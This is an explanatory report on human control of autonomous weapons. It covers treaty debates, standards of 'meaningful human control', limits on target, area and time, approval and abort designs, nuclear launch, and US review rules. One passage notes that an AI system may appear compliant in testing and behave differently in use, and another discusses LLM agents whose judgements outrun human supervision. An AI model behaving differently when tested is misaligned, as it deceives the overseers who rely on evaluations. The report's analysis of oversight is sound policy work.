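If trust did not speed up adoption, oversight would only be a burden on modernisation, though a decent state might still accept it. The claim about making judgements in advance is a response to the military argument for speed. The claim about governments is a prediction about politics, so good engineering cannot make it true.

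### Who has argued for it

In 2018 the US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, whose venture later made the Bumblebee drone. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the NSCAI's 2021 final report, concluded that "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons could be used lawfully if a human commander or operator authorised it. The commissioners thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that its weapons were safe and reliable, and they opposed a global ban.

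The United States led the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which took its final form in November 2023. It begins with the view that military AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". It then lists ten measures for states, which include giving each system well-defined uses, testing it throughout its life, training its users to resist automation bias, and being able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. None forbids a weapon or requires a person to approve each attack. Steene and Jenks note in their paper, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that the declaration, which Steene helped to develop, adds no obligations under international law.

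By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Its standing has since become doubtful. In the summer of 2025, *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, called its future under President Trump "currently uncertain". In February 2026, the United States declined to sign a separate non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, although it had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. China also declined, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

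British defence AI policy puts both aims in its title, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

In their 2023 essay *Toward a Balanced Approach*, in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Seraphin and Miles argue that a "workable and realistic regulatory framework" is possible if engineers, officers and policymakers design it together. They interviewed twelve experts, mostly from industry and academia, and concluded that clear policies lead to better technology and more predictable markets. Both work for an institute that belongs to a defence-industry association, so they have an interest in rules that industry can accept.

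In a more recent defence, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) call the military's adoption of AI inevitable but say it demands strong governance, including oversight throughout a system's life. "Inevitable" is too strong, since governments still choose which systems to buy. Wood's argument about limits set before launch is probably the best recent support. Unlike general calls for good governance, it shows how oversight could work for a fast weapon with no radio link.

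### Better weapons, sooner?

Commanders want weapons that do what they intend, because an unpredictable weapon may miss the enemy or hit their own troops. But this interest is weaker when the errors harm civilians. An army will quickly withdraw a drone that attacks its own vehicles, while a drone that mistakes farmers for fighters may stay in service for months if nobody investigates. Self-interest will therefore lead armies to fund some kinds of testing and not others. A reliable weapon would also help a commander who intends to commit a crime.

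Testing, limits and records make weapons more predictable only up to a point. Seraphin and Miles admit that developers cannot guarantee how a complex system will behave in extreme situations. They also expect autonomy to arrive gradually, through software upgrades, so tests of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Project Ploughshares adds that an AI system may appear compliant in testing and behave differently in use, although this concern applies more to advanced AI models than to the software that steers a small drone. Limits help when testing is incomplete, because a commander can keep the weapon out of untested conditions.

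Whether safeguards speed up modernisation depends partly on how long a weapon stays useful. Suppose an army can launch 1,000 drones a month and 30% of them hit their targets. If it delays launches for three months to test and fix the drones, 50% will hit. Over a year, the tested drones would hit 4,500 targets and the untested ones 3,600. But if the enemy finds a countermeasure after six months, the tested drones would hit only 1,500 targets and the untested ones 1,800.

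Ukraine is closer to the case where the enemy quickly develops a countermeasure, and it has fielded AI guidance that some of its technicians find brittle. An army can shorten testing delays by testing in stages and using early versions only in easy conditions. Even then, testing whether a drone can tell civilians from fighters might not help it hit more targets.

Seraphin and Miles offer the F-35 fighter as proof that a weapon can be subject to constraints and still be adopted. Its programme office brings together engineers, air forces and officials from several countries, which helps it adapt the aircraft to each buyer within American export rules. Nine countries were using the F-35 when Seraphin and Miles wrote. But the programme ran years late and far over budget, and the export rules protect American secrets rather than civilians.

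Their more helpful example is the US government's 2014 pause on new funding for "gain-of-function" research, which can change how a virus causes disease. The term was so broad that some work on flu vaccines stopped too. The government later replaced the pause with reviews of the few projects that carried serious risks. Military oversight could also focus on the dangerous cases, with light checks for a missile-defence gun and strict ones for a weapon that seeks out and attacks people.

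### Judgement before the attack

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps alone and the person is still accountable. It said that requiring a person to authorise every step would be "neither realistic nor desirable" and might push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. That danger is real, but a government that required authorisation at every step could also restrict unguided weapons.

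They also accepted that a weapon operating for a long time in a changing city may need more frequent authorisation than one underwater or in space. This makes sense because a judgement can go out of date as conditions change. Suppose scouts confirm that a road is clear, but civilian cars arrive at random, one every two hours on average. If the weapon searches the road for five minutes, the chance that a car will arrive is about 4%. If it searches for two hours, the chance is about 63%.

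A time limit on an attack can replace much of the live supervision needed on a quiet road, but not on a busy street, where somebody arrives every few seconds. There the army has to either use another weapon or check again just before the attack, which takes time and needs a working radio link. So at sea or in a desert, people can often judge an attack beforehand without slowing it down, but in a city they seldom can.

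### What does "appropriate" rule out?

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026). Critics object that such phrases, like "appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy, can mean anything, even a quick glance at a target.

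The United States argues that no single threshold for human oversight suits both a defensive counter-drone system and a loitering munition over a city. This is true, and the law of war already uses flexible terms, such as the duty to take "feasible" precautions. But such terms gain a definite meaning when courts and investigators apply them to cases, which is difficult here because outsiders seldom see how an army at war chooses its targets.

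Mako and Al-Thani see advantages in the American approach, but warn that without stronger safeguards it may become "more formal than substantive". They suggest minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to understand, and stricter control of high-risk functions. A government could adopt all of these and still set different rules for different weapons. For example, it could let one officer switch on a missile-defence gun but require two people to independently check any target in a town. Rules like these would make the word "appropriate" specific enough to prohibit some uses.

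### Rivals and inconvenient safeguards

A government may drop its safeguards because its rivals have none. The NSCAI found little evidence that Russia and China had procedures as rigorous as America's, though any procedures they had were secret. It noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The commissioners feared that competition would lead states to field untested weapons and leave people less time to oversee them.

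The Syrian example partly supports the middle position, since a robot that performs badly gives an army little advantage. Safeguards that burden the army and mainly protect foreign civilians are a harder case. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over restricting military AI. In such a dilemma, each side gains by dropping its own restrictions whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both drop them than if both keep them.

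At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister said that developing AI quickly and using it responsibly "go hand-in-hand", according to Free Press Journal. That is true of the safeguards that make weapons work. The other safeguards depend on governments' respect for the law or for the people at risk, and some governments will not keep them.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's call to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI suggests that American policy has already moved away from restraint. Some supporters of oversight therefore want to put it into law, which is harder to change than a memo. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress calls for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*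 that a Senate amendment to that bill would secure "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force.

### Making bad weapons respectable

Some critics think that combining modernisation with human oversight does harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to build weapons that nobody should have. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports the argument of a Chinese expert named Jin that the United States avoids real constraints while presenting itself as a "responsible user of AI". Neither country signed the declaration in Spain, but China's refusal does not make Jin's criticism wrong.

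Campaigners go further in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (June 2026), arguing that AI in the kill chain is increasing the speed and scale of attacks and creating new risks for accountability. If the main harm comes from the number of attacks, better records and training will do little to reduce it.

Supporters can reply that armies already use these systems, and that regulated use is better than unregulated use. That reply works if oversight changes what armies do. A fair test is which weapons or attacks the safeguards would stop. The 2023 declaration fails that test because it does not identify any weapon as unacceptable.

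### A flat prohibition: nuclear launch

The middle position can pass the test if it includes prohibitions. The NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same.

Oversight works best when people can test a weapon, limit the damage from its mistakes and learn from them. Nobody can test an automated launch system in a real nuclear war, or recall a missile launched by mistake. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can still retaliate after a first strike, so it loses little by waiting for a person to decide. A government could apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons that hunt people in cities, and accept the Red Cross's proposed ban while modernising the rest of its forces.

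The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. The first version of the political declaration, from February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

China had been more hesitant, but on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, and it does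 not define "human control" or provide for inspections.

The NSCAI accepted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could help anyway. This may seem odd, since it expected Russian and Chinese commitments under a weapons treaty to be "empty ones". The difference lies in what each country wants. The table ranks the possible outcomes for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), on the assumption that automating launch is dangerous for everybody:

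| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates launch |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps people in charge | 4 | 1 |
| Country automates launch | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, although the commission called it a prisoner's dilemma. The country prefers to keep people in charge as long as it expects its rival to do so, and a credible pledge can give it that expectation. If the numbers also measure how much the country cares about each outcome, it should keep people in charge whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

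Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who came to value that advantage above mutual restraint would rank automating alone as the best outcome, and the country would want to automate regardless of what its rival did. The situation would then be a true prisoner's dilemma, and an unverifiable pledge would not be enough.

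US law supports the rule, but weakly. According to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section is labelled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, the usual term for a non-binding opinion, and it contains no penalty.

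Nuclear diplomacy has gone badly since the 2024 statement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

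Meanwhile, AI has moved closer to the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI was "now integral" to its mission (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information.

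A person can keep the final decision and still depend on a machine for information about what is happening. Suppose a nuclear attack occurs on one day in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. About 91% of its alarms would be false. If AI compared several sensors and cut false alarms to one day in ten million, about 91% of alarms would be real. This would greatly strengthen human judgement. But real nuclear attacks are too rare to provide data for testing the system, so a president could not be sure whether an alarm came from a system whose alarms are mostly real or one whose alarms are mostly false.

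The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for these new risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard would require confirmation from a second warning system that shares no software with the first, and would show the president where the two disagree.

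## What must a person know and be able to do to control an autonomous weapon?

To control an autonomous weapon, a person must know what it can recognise, what it is likely to mistake for a target, and who else is in the area where it will operate. The person does not have to steer it, but must be able to limit where, when and how often it attacks, and to stop it if there is time. Many governments roughly accept this, but they disagree about whether any particular control should be compulsory.

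### Four standards

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the rival standards. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36, a campaign group that helped to introduce the phrase, treats a weapon as autonomous even if people give it nominal input after activation. The group says states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a similar prohibition and adds that the substance matters more than the term.

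The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from the Geneva talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of that December, lists what it involves. A human must assess the legal obligations. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting its targets, area, operating time and number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission, and either people must be able to deactivate it or it must be able to disable itself. The draft uses only the word "should" for states' duty to ensure these things, so a government could treat the list as advice.

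The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no such list. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, say that in practice it means operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system's functions. Their reading is stricter than the usual one, under which a person can meet the standard by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

In March 2026, the United States proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", which describes a person's attitude more than their abilities. An officer could be honest and careful and still have no way to stop the weapon. The wording resembles NATO's principles on military AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

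| Standard | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when | Keep real control over each use of force | Weapons that people supervise only in name |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The weapon's likely effects in those circumstances | Limit the attack, and deactivate the weapon or rely on it to disable itself | Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit |
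| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Whatever the weapon and situation require | Weapons designed in a way that leaves no room for that judgement |
| Good faith human judgement and care | What an honest, careful person would find out | Nothing specific | Dishonest or careless use |

### Why the United States rejects "control"

The United States argues that the law of armed conflict requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but not control over a machine. It also fears that a fixed standard of control would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore the standard. Mako and Al-Thani add that a rigid rule could keep operators controlling weapons manually at all times, which would be too slow against fast-moving threats. Finally, the United States objects that talk of controlling machines distracts from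 the people who must answer for an attack, namely the commanders, the operators, and those who design or approve the weapon.

The Red Cross replied to the legal point in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. An artillery crew, for example, cannot steer a shell, but it can choose the shell, the aiming point and the moment to fire. The Red Cross also said that the draft's measures reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones.

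This reply answers most of the American objection, because people can control a weapon's effects while letting it act alone. Some proposals went further, and Singapore objected to a phrase that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to react, so nobody could intervene meaningfully once it was operating.

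The campaign Stop Killer Robots answers the point about accountability in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. That is too strong, because, as Sparrow's critics argue, an officer can be blamed for launching an uncontrollable weapon. But accountability is a poor substitute for control, just as blaming a driver is a poor substitute for brakes, because blame after the fact does not help the person who was hit.

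In September the expert group reversed the word order of its phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest continuous human control over a running system. Turkey said for the record that the new wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

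Who decides what "control" means matters more than the word itself. Russia calls human control an important way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law, but wants each state to choose the form it takes, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. On those terms, a state could agree to human control without changing anything it does.

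### Responsive and traceable

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn "meaningful human control" into conditions that engineers could design for. They began with a theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. It requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the first condition, because they can see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger yet be unable to do it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons but fails the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these conditions to weapons, which they treat as part of the process by which people act.

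Their first condition, which they call "tracking", is that the weapon must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts were different in a way that mattered, the weapon would have to behave differently. For example, if a commander does not want to strike when children are present, the weapon meets the condition only if it would hold back whenever children were there, and would not hold back because it wrongly detected some.

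A good record is not enough to show that a weapon identifies targets by the right features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, a drone trained mainly on pictures of tanks on muddy tracks could mistake a tractor on a muddy track for a tank.

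Their second condition, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must know, or be in a position to know, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others can rightly blame them for those effects. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, nobody meets the condition.

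Meeting it takes a lot of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using such a weapon. Put as questions, they are:

1. How do its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of a weapon that people operate, and may civilians be present?
2. Can it comply with the law in this particular place?
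3. Might the mission need closer supervision than usual?
4. Could staff deactivate it immediately?
5. Could an enemy tamper with its software or take it over?
6. How well have its operators trained, both technically and in the law?

A general can't work all this out alone, so designers have to provide the answers in a form that a busy officer can use.

On this account, having a person in the loop is not enough for control, and it is not always necessary. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may understand nothing about the attack, while an officer who launches a well-understood weapon into suitable conditions may control it without watching it. The Harpy, for example, responds to radar signals but not to people near the radar. An officer who knows the area is empty can make up for that weakness, because the missing information would not change the decision. The same weapon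 would fail the first condition if it were used over a town.

The account's main weakness is that it does not settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, since the weapon does what the commander wants. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. A government that adopted their conditions would still need to use the law of armed conflict to determine which reasons the weapon must respond to, and to decide how reliably it must do so.

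### Why people are involved, how, and over what

Governments may also want different things from human involvement. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025), argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that policies need to distinguish these ways before they can reduce any risk. Her framework separates the purposes, types and targets of human involvement, according to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works.

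The purposes of human involvement include safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. The types of involvement include controlling the system, making a judgement, deliberating, and making sure that the system preserves a commander's intent. The targets are what a policy is supposed to govern, which could be one weapon, its effects, or the whole sequence of steps that leads to an attack.

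Where people should be involved depends on the purpose of human control. For safety, they should be involved wherever they reduce mistakes, and a ship's gun may make fewer mistakes if nobody has to approve each shot. Responsibility requires a named person with enough knowledge and authority, who might do most of their work before launch. Dignity, at least as Heyns understands it, requires someone to deliberate about using force against the people who will die. A single officer approving targets at a screen might satisfy one of these purposes but not the others.

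Her distinctions also explain some of the argument in Geneva. When American diplomats object to "control", they seem to mean control of the machine, while the Red Cross means control of the attack's effects.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, proposes that, whatever the purpose, human judgement must at minimum be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for what happened. If investigators asked why a missile hit a particular truck, they should be able to point to something a person decided. An officer's judgement that the trucks at that depot were carrying ammunition would meet this standard, but the fact that an officer switched the system on would not be enough.

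### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Limiting in advance what a weapon may do has wide support. In 2023 the expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The type of target matters because some objects stop being lawful targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a military target while the army uses it, but may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. A tank or a military radar is much less likely to lose that status. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature". Earlier drafts in Geneva included such a rule, but the July 2026 draft did not.

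The effect of limiting area and time is easiest to see with numbers. As an illustration, suppose a weapon is looking for military trucks. In each square kilometre, two civilian trucks that resemble the target appear every hour, and the weapon misidentifies 1% of them. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

look-alike trucks per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × error rate

If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for three hours, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 2 × 10 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.6. Limiting the search to 2 square kilometres and half an hour cuts that number by a factor of 30, to 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02. The chance of at least one wrongful attack falls from about 45% to about 2%.

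The calculation assumes that civilian traffic is steady and evenly spread, that the weapon covers the whole area and assesses each truck once, and that its mistakes are independent. It also assumes that every mistake leads to an attack, that the weapon has enough ammunition, and that nobody stops it. If the weapon assessed each truck ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it would misidentify nearly 10% of them, and the larger search would produce almost six wrongful attacks. Real errors are often not independent. If the weapon mistakes one milk lorry for a missile launcher, it may well misidentify the rest of the fleet too.

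Smaller searches also find fewer real targets. If military trucks are spread as evenly as civilian ones, the commander would need 30 small missions to find as many as the large mission, and 30 × 0.02 is again 0.6. So limits on area and time do not automatically reduce the civilian harm per military success, but they do when the commander uses good information to send the weapon to areas with enemy forces and no civilians. They also let the commander recheck that information between missions.

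A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a mistake that nobody anticipated. A munition with one warhead can attack only once. For a drone carrying ten bombs, software could require new permission after the first attack, so that a person could check the result before the drone repeated an error. The text that opened the September debate had dropped the reference to the number of attacks. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it restored, since a limit on "scale" alone is vaguer. A cap should also cover the whole operation, or an army could evade it by launching more drones.

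### Approval, veto and abort

An approval system needs a person's permission to attack, while a veto system will attack unless someone stops it. An abort function lets someone cancel an attack that has already begun.

Approval and veto systems behave differently when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose an operator fails to answer for five targets out of 100, because of distraction or a bad radio link. A weapon that needs approval leaves those five alone, while one that only allows a veto attacks them all without a human check. A veto is therefore much better suited to a gun defending a ship from missiles, where failing to fire could kill the crew, than to a drone hunting vehicles near a town.

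A person needs information to assess if their approval of a strike is to involve judgement. The Cove suggests several procedures for officers who receive targets from AI. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. Another requires a second officer to agree when the risk to civilians passes a set threshold. A legal adviser would also ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. These are proposals rather than established practice, and they do not show how well people would perform the checks under pressure.

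An abort function is useful only if there is time to use it. A munition diving straight down from 1,000 metres at 100 metres a second will hit the ground in ten seconds. If the video and command delays total three seconds, the operator has seven seconds to notice a child, decide to abort and press the button. After an abort, the munition also needs somewhere safe to go. A slower or shallower dive would give the operator more time, but it would also give the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

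### When the link fails

A drone that loses its radio link can fly home, circle until the link returns, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or go on searching for targets. Someone has to choose one of these responses before launch, because nobody can send the drone instructions while the link is down.

If drones always flew home when their link failed, an enemy could defeat every one of them with a jammer. A drone that circles may run out of fuel over people's homes. Finishing an approved attack is usually the best compromise if the target is close. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel has argued that once people have determined the specific target, they have already made the critical judgement. That is reasonable if the drone is ten seconds from a tank, but less convincing an hour later, when the tank's crew may have surrendered. A sensible rule might let the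 drone finish only if it was within, say, 30 seconds of the target when the link failed and the target was still clearly in view.

When a weapon loses its link to the operator, the riskiest choice is to let it keep searching for new targets. A weapon that needed human approval then becomes one that no human can supervise, and the operator can no longer see what it is doing. An army that allows this should set the same limits on area, time and target type as it would for a weapon that never had a link.

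Self-deactivation lets a time limit work even if nobody can reach the weapon. The weapon might blow itself up, disable its fuse or shut down its power. An explosion can hurt people below, however, and a disabled munition may still contain explosives. The mechanism can also fail. If 1,000 munitions find no target and 2% of them fail to disarm themselves, 20 live weapons will be left on the ground.

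The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a munition that nobody could recall would meet this requirement if it destroyed itself after two hours, whatever happened before then.

### Software that changes the plan

All these limits depend on the weapon following its instructions. The December draft therefore says that a weapon must not be able to significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. A drone could still choose its own route around a hill. Turkey said it understood the final text to allow this kind of autonomy within limits a person had already authorised.

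AI agents built on large language models are harder to confine in this way, because people value them for working out the details themselves. Davidovic imagines a commander telling such an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asking it to find out which. The agent would break the order into smaller tasks, direct sensors, decide which reports to trust, and choose when to consult a person. If it had a record of shade once changing a vehicle's apparent colour, it might accept a less certain identification next time. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for technology of this kind, which would let people command uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

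Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage a battle when lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. A person might still approve the final strike, but the agent would have made the judgements that made this truck the target. She thinks people could supervise so much activity in real time only with more AI, which would also have to interpret events.

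Her warning is sound, but her conclusion goes too far. Staff officers also interpret orders, choose sources and decide what to tell the commander, yet people still regard the commander as in control. One important difference from software agents is that the commander can question those officers and punish them for negligence. But an army could require an agent to show the original images and reports behind each recommendation, and a person could check them without following every earlier step. That would be feasible for ten targets a day but probably not for a thousand. An army that wants to use these agents and keep control may therefore have to accept fewer attacks than the software could support.

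### Logs

A log lets people find out afterwards what the weapon did and who allowed it. Annett and Giordano recommend a continuous archive of how the system functioned, the sequence of its decisions and its operators' instructions, for use in legal reviews and in revising tactics. The Cove recommends that units record the AI model behind each strike, its reported confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data.

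Keeping such a log is difficult for a weapon that destroys itself on impact. It can transmit pictures until then, but jamming may block them. The most dependable record is the one the army makes before launch. It should include the software version, the target description, the limits on area and time, what the commander knew about civilians, and who gave the order. This record would show whether the decision to launch was reasonable, but not what the weapon's sensors detected.

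Human Rights Watch objected when a requirement that a weapon's effects be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible was removed from an earlier draft in Geneva. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft again had requirements of this kind for how the weapons operate. Such requirements matter for controlling weapons as well as for assigning blame, because commanders need accurate error rates to set sensible limits. Suppose reviewers went through the recordings of the truck-hunting weapon and found that it had misidentified 12 of the 300 civilian trucks it passed. Its error rate would be 4% rather than 1%, and the three-hour search would be expected to cause 2.4 wrongful attacks instead of 0.6. The weapon would have logged all 12 as correct identifications, so the army would learn of the problem only if someone looked at the pictures.

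## How are autonomous weapons tested and approved before use?

The error rates that commanders rely on have to come from tests. In the United States, the service that wants an autonomous weapon must test it and submit it to a legal review. Unless the weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before development, and three must approve it again before use. These rules are fairly demanding as written, but outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies them. In 2025, the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in the office that independently checks its weapons tests.

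### Which weapons need senior approval

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy military trucks and attacks any it finds. Under Directive 3000.09, this autonomous weapon needs what the Department of Defense calls a senior review. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
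- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance) against objects

The two exemptions for defence cover only weapons that attack objects. A ship's missile-defence gun is exempt, but a sentry gun that fired on people would need senior approval even if a soldier watched it constantly. The truck-hunting drone is not exempt, because it searches for targets.

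The Army could avoid the review by having an operator pick out each truck. If it later added a mode in which the drone selected targets itself, it would need approval, and commanders may not use a non-exempt weapon unless it has been approved. But the service that wants the weapon makes the initial decision on its class, and a working group of officials advises on borderline cases only when a service asks. A service that wants a weapon quickly has an obvious reason to call a borderline one semi-autonomous, and some weapons, such as Russia's Molniya drone, are hard to classify.

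### The two approvals

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
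| Limits and bystanders | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

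All three officials must agree each time. They are senior, but their review is not independent because they all answer to the defense secretary.

In smaller programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so the Army could experiment with the drone for some time before anyone senior reviewed it. But the directive defines fielding broadly, so the Army would still need the second approval once troops used the drone on operations, even if it called the drone a prototype.

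The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The three officials therefore decide what level of unintended attacks is acceptable, and they do not have to publish it.

### The waiver, and whether anyone has used the process

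The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials involved in the two approvals can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply under a waiver, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had been met.

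It is hard to tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no proposal had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Michael Horowitz, the official who was working on the 2023 revision, also confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the revision.

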